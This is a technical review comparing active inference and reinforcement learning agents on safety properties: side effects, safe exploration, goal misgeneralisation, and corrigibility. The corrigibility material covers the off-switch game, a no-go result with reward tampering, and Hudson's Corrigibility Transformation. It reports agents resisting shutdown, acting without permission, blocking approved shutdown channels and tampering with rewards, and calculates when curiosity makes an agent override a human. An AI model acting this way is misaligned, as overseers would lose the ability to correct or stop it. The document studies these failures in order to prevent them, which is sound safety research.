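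The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode for Q-learning agents. Box is the environment described above, and in Soko-coin the agent has to collect two coins without getting two boxes stuck.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
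| Future tasks, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

A reward for being able to return to the starting state protects the vase but not the box. After pushing the box aside, the agent can push it back but ends up on the wrong side of it. The agent therefore loses the reward whichever way it pushes the box, so it takes the shortest route. The future-task reward still differs between a box in a corner and one that can move.

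The exact version of the method ran out of memory with three boxes, and the neural approximation is less reliable. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the comparison prevents interference only in environments without chance events. Someone also has to define "doing nothing", which is difficult for, say, a robot that is already carrying something.

Expected free energy (EFE) has no term equivalent to the future-task reward. An EFE agent favours varied future states, but this doesn't necessarily preserve its ability to do future tasks. If a vase could shatter in many different ways, breaking it would make the future more varied but rule out every task that needs the vase. A designer could add the future-task reward to an active inference agent's log preferences, but the protection against side effects would then come from the added reward.

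### A tile that may be harmful

EFE does make specific predictions about safe exploration. The calculations below follow from the formulas given earlier and do not come from the literature.

Suppose an agent stands next to an unfamiliar tile that harms it with some fixed but unknown probability. The agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. It looks one step ahead and scores each move by the expected log preference plus the information gain about its model's parameters, here the tile's probability of harm. Staying put is harmless and gives it no information.

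Harm and no harm are equally likely on a first visit, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the agent already knew the tile's probability of harm, the outcome would still have an average entropy of 0.5 nats. The difference, 0.193 nats, is the information the agent expects to gain about the tile by visiting it. The agent therefore steps on the tile if the expected penalty is below 0.193 nats. Since the chance of harm is one half, the penalty for harm must be below 0.386 nats.

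| Visits so far | Expected chance of harm | Information from the next visit, in nats | Greatest harm the agent would risk, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.386 |
| One, harmless | 0.33 | 0.137 | 0.410 |
| One, harmful | 0.67 | 0.137 | 0.205 |
| Two, both harmful | 0.75 | 0.104 | 0.139 |

If the penalty for harm is 0.3 nats, the agent tries the tile once and stays away if it gets hurt. If the penalty is 0.2 nats, it tries the tile again after being hurt once, because the information it still expects to gain outweighs the penalty.

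Strong preferences prevent this. If the agent gives "unharmed" a preference of 0.99 and "harmed" 0.01, the penalty for harm is 4.595 nats. The expected penalty for a first visit is 2.298 nats, about twelve times the information the visit offers, so the agent never steps on the tile and never learns whether it was safe.

However, the penalty is fixed, while information from different sources adds up. If stepping on the tile also tested eleven other unknowns of the same kind, the visit would yield 2.318 nats and the agent would step on it. How safely the agent explores therefore depends on both how much there is to learn and how bad the harm is. AXIOM's early collisions, which lost it points but were highly informative, are an example in a working agent.

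The agent above counts only information about parameters. An agent that used the full EFE would accept more expected harm, up to 0.886 nats on a first visit, because the full formula also counts the unpredictability of the outcome as a benefit, worth 0.693 nats. This benefit comes from the entropy inside the risk term, the term that supposedly makes the agent cautious.

An RL agent with the same beliefs, penalty and bonuses would make the same choices. Without a bonus, a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would try the tile only if the result might improve a later decision, for example by revealing a safe shortcut. A Q-learning agent that makes 10% of its moves at random would do worse than both when the harm is severe. With four directions to choose from, it would step onto the tile at random on 2.5% of its moves from the neighbouring square, however much harm the tile did. An active inference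 agent with strong preferences could well beat this kind of baseline even if EFE offered no particular advantage.

A designer could also remove the information term from the agent's objective. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), a simulated rat in an unfamiliar maze avoids places it has already visited and covers the maze almost optimally, but this exploration disappears when its objective omits information about parameters. The rat would have no reason to try a dangerous place out of curiosity, but it would also learn less about the safe ones.

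### A vase on the shortest path

The vase is a simpler case because the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose it knows that the short route will break the vase and the long route will not, and it scores the state of the vase once, at the end. Nothing is ambiguous or random, and *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) points out that EFE reduces to the negative log preference in such cases.

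If the agent prefers "intact" and "broken" equally, it takes the short route. If it gives "intact" a preference of 0.99, the penalty for breaking the vase is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.595 nats. With a penalty of 1 per step, as in the gridworlds, the agent would take up to four extra steps to avoid breaking the vase. An RL agent with a penalty of 4.595 for a broken vase would do the same.

The box needs less protection. The safe route scores only 2 points less than the short one. An active inference agent that used the visible reward as its log preference would take the safe route if it also gave "box still movable" a preference above 0.881. That preference doesn't follow from the visible reward, so the agent's designer would have to know that the box mattered, and an RL designer who knew that could add a penalty.

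The two agents differ when the route might break the vase but isn't certain to. The table shows how much worse each agent rates a risky route than a safe one of the same length. The EFE agent again uses the full formula and gives "intact" a preference of 0.99.

| Chance of breaking the vase | Cost to an RL agent with the penalty | Cost to an EFE agent, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.595 | 4.595 |
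| 50% | 2.298 | 1.604 |
| 10% | 0.460 | 0.134 |
| 1% | 0.046 | −0.010 |

The EFE agent is less careful than the RL agent in every row but the first, because its objective rewards unpredictable outcomes. It slightly prefers the risky route when the chance of breakage is 1%, since that probability matches its preferences exactly. If it had uniform preferences over whether the vase breaks, it would favour a route with a 50% chance of breakage by 0.693 nats. The caution claim is therefore backwards for agents with matching penalties and preferences. As with the dial, an entropy bonus would make the RL agent behave like the EFE agent.

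### Protection depends on what the preferences cover

Active inference researchers who want an agent to avoid something usually write that into its objective. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) assigns "ineligible" states a high cost, equal to the log of a small value, much like an RL penalty. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (2021) instead limits the probability of a violation. This expresses a safety requirement more directly than a preference does, because the designer can state the acceptable probability. RL researchers also use explicit constraints, as Safety Gymnasium shows.

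Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues go further and sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Their agent has preferences over how much harm another agent suffers, and they suggest a preference that falls exponentially as harm increases. Taking its negative logarithm gives an ordinary linear penalty, so doubling the harm doubles the penalty. Harm is hard to measure because they define it as how improbable events are under the other agent's model of the world, which their agent would have to infer. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built agents able to do this.

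They also propose that the agent learn such preferences from data. This would extend the protection to things nobody thought to list, but only if the agent learned the right preferences. In *Active inference*, agents that first fell into the hole in Frozen Lake learned to seek it.

Experimenters could use the box environment to test whether minimizing EFE prevents side effects that the preferences don't cover. They would give an active inference agent and a model-based RL agent the same world model and planner. The active inference agent would have uniform preferences over the box, and the RL agent would have no penalty involving it. Based on the calculations above, both agents should push the box into the corner once they know the environment. If the active inference agent reliably pushed it to the right instead, and stopped doing so when the experimenters replaced EFE with expected reward,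 that would be good evidence that the EFE objective itself limits side effects.

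## Deference to human correction and shutdown

An agent defers if it lets a person veto its plans or stop it. Experimenters can measure this by giving the agent ways to act without permission, refuse a stop signal or disable the off switch, and counting how often it uses them. As in tests of safe exploration, they also need to record how often the agent finishes its task.

Safety researchers call the broader property corrigibility. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe it as whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five requirements from Soares and colleagues (2015). The agent should shut down when asked, not stop people from asking, not bring about its own shutdown, build only successors that meet the same requirements, and otherwise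 pursue its goal.

Most goals, whether set as preferences in active inference or as rewards in reinforcement learning, give an agent a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. Designers can give either kind of agent a reason to defer by making it unsure what a person wants and having it treat the person's decisions as evidence. An active inference agent also values information gain, which can then make it defer slightly more or considerably less than a reward maximiser.

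### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that aims to maximise a human's utility and is considering an act. The human knows what the act is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the act and wait for the human to either permit it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot could clear a pile of papers off a desk. Doing so is worth 2 if the papers are rubbish, which has a probability of 0.6, and −2 if they are someone's notes. (These numbers are invented.) Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, she lets it clear the papers only when they are rubbish, so waiting is worth 1.2 on average. The robot gains 0.8 by deferring because the human stops it from clearing away the notes.

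Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The decision gives the robot information, and information can't lower a reward maximiser's expected reward if getting it carries no penalty.

The result depends on the robot's model of the human. If the robot treats her decision as random, it learns nothing about the act from her decision, so waiting for it is never better than whichever is better of acting and switching off.

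The human also has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the example of the papers, if the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 2(1-e) - 0.4 \times 2e = 1.2 - 2e$$

This exceeds 0.4, the value of acting at once, as long as *e* is below 0.40. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of human error.

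Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so making it as unsure as possible is not a solution. They also show that excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Nayebi reports that Garber and colleagues found that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can reduce the robot's incentive to defer when neither has full information.

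### Which agents can doubt their goals

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* claims that a standard RL agent has "no principled mechanism" for resolving its uncertainty about whether its reward is correct, because the reward is external to its inference, unlike an active inference agent's preferences.

The claim is true of an RL agent with a fixed reward function. Uncertainty about the reward wouldn't change how such an agent behaves in an ordinary MDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves as if its reward function were the average of all the possible ones.

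The off-switch game changes this because the human's decision is evidence about the reward. Formally, what she wants is part of the hidden state and her decision is an observation, so the robot faces a POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already developed the general approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot maximises a reward it can't observe and must infer from human behaviour. It belongs to a family called assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell discussed in an interview with Filan (2021). RL researchers therefore had a method for resolving uncertainty about the reward roughly ten years before the claim appeared.

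*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* acknowledges that Bayesian RL and POMDP methods can represent uncertainty, but says they often do so with additional components. An active inference agent also needs something added to make it defer to humans. For most of its discussion, the paper assumes that the designer specifies the preference model, and an agent with a fixed *p*(*o* | *C*) is no more uncertain about its goal than one with a fixed reward.

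An active inference agent can learn parameters of its preference model, but that alone doesn't make it defer to human correction. The Frozen Lake agents that learned their preferences came to prefer whatever they observed most often, including the hole. An agent can treat a veto as evidence about what a person wants only if the designer specifies how the two are related, and the same is true for RL agents.

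### When curiosity competes with the human

Suppose an active inference agent faces the choice about the papers, and its log preference equals the act's worth. It scores each option by adding the information it expects to gain about whether the act is good to the option's expected worth. The results below are calculated from the formulas for the off-switch game and expected free energy (EFE), not taken from the literature.

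The agent starts with 0.673 nats of uncertainty about the act. Acting at once removes all of this uncertainty if the agent would see the result. Waiting also removes it if the human permits the act, because the agent then carries it out. But after a veto, the agent knows only that the human objected, and she may be wrong.

If *e* is 0.3, for example, the human vetoes the act with a probability of 0.46, and after a veto there is a 39% chance that the act was good. The agent therefore forgoes an average of 0.308 nats of information by waiting. This outweighs the 0.2 units of reward it would gain by deferring, so it acts without permission.

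If the agent will not see the result, perhaps because someone will sort through the papers after it has left, it can learn only from the human's decision, so curiosity favours waiting. The table shows how much better each agent rates waiting than acting at once.

| Chance that the human is wrong | Reward maximiser | EFE agent, acting reveals the worth | EFE agent, acting reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
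| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.473 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.428 | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 0.400 | 0.142 | 0.586 |
| 0.3 | 0.200 | −0.108 | 0.279 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.333 | 0.019 |
| **Agent defers while the chance is below** | **0.40** | **about 0.255** | **about 0.41** |

Curiosity can therefore weaken deference much more than it strengthens it. The benefit in the last column is small near the threshold because the decision of a human who is wrong 40% of the time provides very little information.

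The effect also depends on the stakes. If the act were worth 20 or −20, the agent that learns by acting would defer while *e* was below about 0.38, close to the reward maximiser's threshold. If the act were worth 0.5 or −0.5, its threshold would fall to about 0.09. Curiosity is most likely to make the agent override the human in decisions it considers minor, which is dangerous if it underestimates the stakes.

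In the first row, curiosity makes no difference when acting reveals the worth, because a veto from an infallible human proves that the act is bad. This would change if bad acts could vary in severity. Suppose the act is worth 0.5 with a probability of 0.6, and −0.25 or −0.75 with a probability of 0.2 each. Deferring to an infallible human gains 0.2 units of reward, but it leaves an average of 0.277 nats unlearned because a veto doesn't reveal which bad outcome she prevented. The EFE agent gives the lost information more weight than the reward, so it acts without permission. The guarantee that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for rational humans therefore does not extend to agents that value information for its own sake.

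An RL agent with the same information bonus as an active inference agent would make the same choices. Even a reward maximiser without the bonus might bypass the human if it could later use what it learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information may have a reason to disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide whether to act.

### A no-go result for reward maximisers

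Nayebi argues that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every POMDP with three features:

- an action, OFF, after which the agent receives no more reward
- an action, REWIRE, that replaces all later rewards with a constant, $\bar{r}$, more than twice the highest genuine reward
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but the reward function scores as positive.

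The proof converts the POMDP into a belief MDP and compares the values of the actions. OFF is worth 0, so the agent won't choose it if it expects a positive total reward from continuing. REWIRE is worth $\bar{r}/(1-\gamma)$, more than any sequence of genuine rewards, so the agent tampers whenever it can. Nayebi also adds a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to cause one.

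This does not contradict the off-switch game. The robot in that game maximises the human's actual utility and can't rewrite it, while Nayebi's agent maximises a fixed reward that is wrong about catastrophes.

As stated, the result does not cover EFE agents, because the expected value of Nayebi's reward is linear in the agent's belief and information gain is not. But the proof doesn't rely on this linearity. The equations for a belief MDP hold for any bounded reward on beliefs, and with a finite number of hidden states, information gain can't exceed the logarithm of that number. The same comparisons would apply to an EFE agent if the log preferences were shifted so that being off is worth 0, and $\bar{r}$ were more than twice the highest possible sum of log preference and information gain. Information gain also strengthens the argument about shutdown, because an agent may still be able to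 gain information when it has no reward left to earn.

The argument has weaknesses that apply to both kinds of agent. OFF is the agent's own action, and nothing in the proof represents a human asking it to shut down. An agent that keeps working when nobody has asked it to stop is behaving as required. The conclusion about resistance follows only if continuing remains more valuable after a request to stop. The tampering step also assumes that the agent counts the new constant as reward. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function or preferences would see no benefit in having different ones later, although it might still tamper with its sensors.

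Nayebi's solution scores the agent on five things separately and adds the scores with unequal weights. The highest priority is waiting for approval, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. On the first score, the agent gets 1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps between the weights, the best policy in a one-round off-switch game is always to wait, even if the human makes mistakes.

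In this design, the agent defers because the designer rewards waiting, not because it doubts its goal. Two of the scores are non-linear in the agent's beliefs, since they penalise the absolute size of a change in an expected value. Non-linearity is therefore compatible with deference but does not guarantee it. A designer could add the same scores to an active inference agent's log preferences, but the gaps would also have to outweigh any information the agent could gain by not waiting.

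The guarantee is weaker over many rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5 or more, increasing the weight on waiting isn't enough to satisfy the theorem's condition, and Nayebi suggests also limiting the size of the rewards. Many RL agents use a discount factor near 0.99.

### The Corrigibility Transformation as a test bed

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the off-switch game assumes an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to build in general. Hudson's alternative modifies almost any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown or a change of goal through an approved channel.

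The agent first gets the option of refusing such a request at no cost, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing one. It then receives a new reward for each choice:

$$R_C = Q_G(s,a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{accepts}]$$

$Q_G$ is the total the agent would expect under its original goal if it took the same action but refused any request. The last term, δ, is a bonus for being willing to accept a request. The agent considers only the immediate reward, so it chooses the action that would be best if it could refuse requests, but still accepts them.

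Suppose the goal is worth 32, the bonus is 8, the discount factor is 0.95, and the direct route has a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. The direct route takes six moves, and a detour to a button that blocks these requests increases that to ten. The route lengths are invented, but the other numbers match Hudson's experiment. The four options compare as follows.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
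|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Go straight and accept | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Press the button first and accept | 19.2 | 27.2 |

Hudson tested the method in a gridworld based on one of Leike and colleagues' safety environments. To reach the goal, the agent must cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. One tile represents the approved channel, whose signal the agent can refuse, and the other an unapproved channel. Each tile has a button that disables it. The agent should disable only the unapproved tile and accept a shutdown from the approved one.

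Hudson trained five versions of an actor-critic agent with 64 seeds each. Each agent trained on 512 demonstration episodes of good routes, then on 1,024 episodes of its own play. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent did the following when both tiles were active.

| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Blocked the approved channel | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
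| Standard | 6 | 78 | 11 | 88 |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6 | 78 | 11 | 86 |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9 | 75 | 11 | 86 |
| Unable to refuse | 0 | 0 | 63 | 48 |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

The tile sends a signal only 90% of the time, and the transformed agent accepted shutdown about as often as that allowed. When the approved tile was inactive, the agent reached the goal in every run, so it still pursued the task. The agent that couldn't refuse usually blocked the channel instead, so forbidding one kind of resistance isn't enough.

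The comparison with rewarded shutdown is less convincing. A reward of 128 is four times the value of the goal, so a well-trained agent should have accepted shutdown, and Hudson notes that the best policy would return to the tile until it got a signal. The agent probably hadn't trained long enough. The demonstrations contained only moves that refuse shutdown, and the agent receives the 128 points only when it accepts a signal. The transformed agent, by contrast, gets its bonus for every move on which it is willing to accept one.

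In Hudson's second gridworld, the agent picks fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision can trigger a request to change its goal. When fruit was plentiful, the agent accepted almost as many requests with a large reward for accepting (96%) as with the transformation (98%). When fruit was scarce, it accepted 74% with the reward and 95% with the transformation.

None of Hudson's agents minimises EFE, but an agent that does could be run in the first gridworld. If its log preferences matched the original reward, it would probably refuse shutdown as the standard agent did, because being switched off would stop it from reaching the goal and from learning anything more. The transformation should also work on such an agent, because Hudson extends the proof to POMDPs by treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state, and EFE can be written as a reward on beliefs.

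But this gridworld would not test the thresholds calculated above. Its tiles send signals at random, like the lightning in the off-switch game, so a signal contains no information about whether the agent's plan is good. The comparisons from Frozen Lake to AXIOM do not test the thresholds either, because none of them let a person veto or stop the agent. To test them, an experimenter could make the signal depend on the plan's hidden worth and vary how often the signal is wrong. With payoffs of 2 and −2 and a signal that is wrong 30% of the time, a reward maximiser should wait for permission, while an EFE agent that can learn the plan's worth by carrying it out should go ahead without permission.

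## Keeping the right goal when conditions change

A robot that works well in one building can fail in another, either because it can no longer find its way around or because it navigates as skilfully as before but goes to the wrong place. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the second failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. They consider this more dangerous than losing the ability to act, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad states. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward was correct throughout training.

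### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. When they put the coin in random places after training, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

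Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that moved right and jumped at random did almost as well, at 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small lead probably came from avoiding hazards. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

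The agent's actor had apparently learned to go right and its critic to value the end wall, so the agent had no single clear substitute goal. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to being just in front of it. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to the critic's values.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the intended goal from its substitute in two of their three maze games, and about 1% in the third. If only 1% of levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, which may be too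 little for training to correct.

The proposed remedy is to train on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The strongest version was robust even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it required the exact best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated that score from experience.

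### Four ways of giving an active inference agent its goal

Whether an active inference agent would make the same mistake depends on where its preferences come from. The predictions here follow from how such agents work, not from experiments.

Suppose first that the agent prefers a high reward signal, as many engineered agents do. Moving the coin doesn't change this preference, but the agent still has to predict where the reward will appear. If it learned its model only from levels with the coin at the end, it may expect the reward there and run past the coin. It can correct this mistaken prediction if it still observes rewards and keeps learning.

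An agent that observes its reward can still pursue the wrong goal if it has not learned to use that information. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an RL agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, even though it could observe its past reward.

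A designer could instead give the agent a preference for touching the coin. This removes the ambiguity if the agent can still recognise a coin, but it may not, since AXIOM treated recoloured objects as new types. The advantage comes from planning with an explicit goal, so a model-based RL agent given a reward for the same observation would also have it.

Goal images bring the ambiguity back, because an image of success from the training levels would show both the coin and the end wall, and the agent might look for either. Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze where an RL agent had learned to reach a yellow line. The agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Using several goal images with the coin in different places would be safer than using one.

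The agent can also learn its preferences from experts. Shin and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations to predict what an expert would observe next, then used that prediction as the agent's preference. This helped most in Mountain Car, where the car must first back away from the goal. An agent with a fixed preference for the goal position learned little there. But on CartPole, directly copying the experts' actions worked better.

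Shin and colleagues did not change the tasks after training. In CoinRun, if experts always found the coin at the end of the level, their demonstrations would fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues point out that inverse RL, which infers a reward from behaviour, has the same problem.

A preference learned this way can also be wrong about scenes the experts never encountered. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simulated car's preference distribution to expert driving on clear roads. The distribution scored scenes with an obstacle as 24.6 nats more preferable than clear ones.

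### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

The form of a preference affects behaviour even when the goal is clear. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* compares four forms in a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right in four moves. A hard preference puts almost all the probability on one square, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from the goal. Shaped preferences name a different target for each step.

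With hard, shaped preferences, all ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, the success rate dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered to at least 60% in most episodes. Agents with shaped preferences settled on one route, while those without shaping eventually found all six.

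The unshaped agents sometimes rated untried plans above plans that they knew would work. In an invented example, the goal square has a preference of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar route to the goal spends three steps on squares with a preference of 0.01, so its total risk is 13.90 nats. An untried plan has a risk of only 7.62 nats if the agent considers all nine squares equally likely at each step. A shaped preference that gives 0.92 to the route's square at every step lowers the familiar route's risk to 0.33 nats, so the agent no longer rates the untried plan higher.

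The paper suggests that agents without shaping might cope better if a route became blocked, because they learn more about the grid. The experiment didn't test this, and it didn't move the goal either. If the goal had moved, all four kinds of agent would probably still have gone to the old corner, because their preferences are for particular squares, not for whatever made the corner valuable.

### Coin or end of level?

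After training in CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level explain the reward equally well. An agent with a single learned estimate commits to one of these explanations, while an agent that gives each a probability of 0.5 can account for its uncertainty.

Suppose success is worth 1, fetching the coin on the way subtracts 0.2, and the agent receives no reward signal during the level. (These numbers are invented.) The table shows each plan's value.

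| Plan | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run straight to the end | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fetch the coin, then run to the end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ask a person, then take the best route | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |

A reward maximiser with these beliefs would fetch the coin and give up to 0.1 of reward to ask first. The answer carries 0.693 nats of information, so an EFE agent with the reward as its log preference, or an RL agent with the same information bonus, would give up to 0.793.

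If the agent could observe the reward, touching the coin would also provide 0.693 nats of information. Running to the end would provide the same amount, because finding no reward there would show that the coin was the goal. Information gain therefore doesn't favour the coin. But an agent with both hypotheses would turn back if it found no reward at the end, while an agent committed to the end of the level would stay at the wall.

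Armstrong and colleagues tested a similar idea without active inference. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compared the training data with images from 50 test levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for each goal. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of levels. When a person chose between the candidates, a single bit of feedback, the figure rose to 71.70%. The agent with this feedback also trained for 100,000 steps on test levels, so some of its gain over the standard agent may come from that training.

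These results support treating the reward as uncertain and learning about it (Bayesian reward learning), as in the off-switch game. Either kind of agent can do this. An agent that considers both the coin and the end of the level as possible goals could also need less training. One level with a reward for a coin in the middle would rule out "end of level", whereas 2% of Langosco and colleagues' training set is 2,000 levels. The Frozen Lake agent recovered from a moved goal after one mistake for the same reason.

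However, the agent needs to consider "coin" a serious possibility. If it gave that hypothesis a probability of only 0.01, the expected information gain from a test would be only 0.056 nats. Running straight to the end would be worth 0.99 on average, compared with 0.8 with the detour, so the agent would run past the coin despite being Bayesian.

A CoinRun agent may not represent the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain about its next action. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. The researchers then trained a separate program on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the raw image, the program asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given only the agent's internal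 features, it asked 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably don't capture the coin. If so, no choice of objective would let the agent test a hypothesis about it.

### What a world model loses when it imagines

An agent may recognise the coin, prefer it and still ignore it if its world model leaves the coin out of its predictions during planning. Kwon and colleagues looked for this kind of omission in their simulated car, which plans by minimising an approximation of EFE. The car uses the same type of world model as DreamerV3, and an extra network detects obstacles from the model's internal state.

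On states the model had just updated from the camera, this detector scored scenes with an obstacle higher than scenes without one in 85% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The figure fell to 79% after one imagined step and 71% after 15 steps.

The agent's information term was a poor signal of whether an obstacle was present. The agent estimated information gain from the disagreement among five networks, which distinguished scenes with obstacles from scenes without them only 52% of the time because the networks all missed the obstacle in the same way.

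With obstacle positions from the simulator and several hand-built aids, the car avoided all 28 obstacles. Without this help, it avoided none of the nine obstacles in a further test, although it stayed an average of 0.28 metres from the centre of its lane. Judged by behaviour alone, this failure looks like goal misgeneralisation. The faulty preference for obstacles cannot be the only cause, because the car still avoided none after Kwon and colleagues corrected it to favour clear roads.

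That result suggests, but doesn't prove, that the planner was losing track of the obstacle. The researchers had removed six aids at once, including built-in steering manoeuvres, so the car may also have been unable to swerve. They also trained only one world model. The detector had learned from observed states, so some of its decline may be due to unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

The same loss could affect RL agents, since DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined sequences, but Kwon and colleagues do not settle whether it does. In a CoinRun comparison, experimenters could train one coin detector on observed states and another on imagined ones. If only the second failed, they would need to fix the world model before drawing conclusions about the agent's goal.

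## How to design a comparison that separates the objective from the architecture

Kwon and colleagues' car shows that a fault in the world model can look like a fault in the agent's preferences. Most published comparisons of active inference and RL agents do not rule out the opposite mistake, which is crediting the objective with what the world model or planner achieved. A better experiment would give both agents the same world model and planner and change only the objective.

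### What the published comparisons held fixed

| Comparison | What the agents shared | What differed | Runs per agent | Did an ablation isolate the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, against Bayesian RL | Rules of movement | Knowledge of the two layouts, objective, action selection | 200 | No |
| CartPole, against Q-learning and actor-critic | Network size, training settings | World model, entropy and information terms | 20 | Yes |
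| Half Cheetah, against soft actor-critic | Task | World model, planner, objective | 5 | No |
| Mountain Car, against the same agent without information gain | World model, planner | Information gain | 5 | Yes |
| dSprites tree-search agent, against a reward maximiser | Networks, one-step planning | Information terms | Not reported | Yes |
| MYOE, against DreamerV3 | Demonstrations, training steps | Preference model, actor's inputs, use of its own successes | 4 | No |
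| AXIOM, against BBF and DreamerV3 | Games, training steps | World model, planner, prior knowledge, image size, tuning | 10 | Yes |

The big wins for active inference come from comparisons that changed several things at once. When an ablation changed only the information term, the results were mixed. Information gain helped in Mountain Car, made almost no difference in CartPole, widened exploration in dSprites without increasing reward, and lowered AXIOM's score in most games. Marković and colleagues' bandit test and Champion and colleagues' dSprites test, which are not in the table, also changed one thing at a time, but the main information term in the dSprites test had the wrong sign.

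The weak relabelling claim is about how exact EFE compares with reward plus a curiosity bonus for learning about the model's parameters, with everything else equal. None of the experiments in the table make that comparison.

### Keeping everything else the same

The world model has to be the same for every agent, but an agent that seeks information collects different data and so learns a different model. Experimenters can solve this by running the comparison in two stages. In the first, every agent plans with the same frozen, trained model, so any difference in behaviour comes from how the agents score their plans. In the second, each agent learns its own model from its own experience. If an advantage appears only in the second stage, it comes from better data.

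AXIOM would be a convenient starting point because experimenters can turn it into a reward maximiser by changing one setting. As its developers describe it, AXIOM's planner ranks the plans by score, keeps the best tenth and carries out the first action of the best one. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant would therefore not change which plans it keeps or which action it takes.

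With some planners, changing the objective can accidentally make the agent more or less random. In the formula that Fountas and colleagues start from, the agent draws its plan at random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the differences in EFE. If two plans differ by 1 nat, the agent chooses the better one 73.1% of the time. Doubling all the scores would raise that to 88.1%. Having every agent take its best plan avoids this problem.

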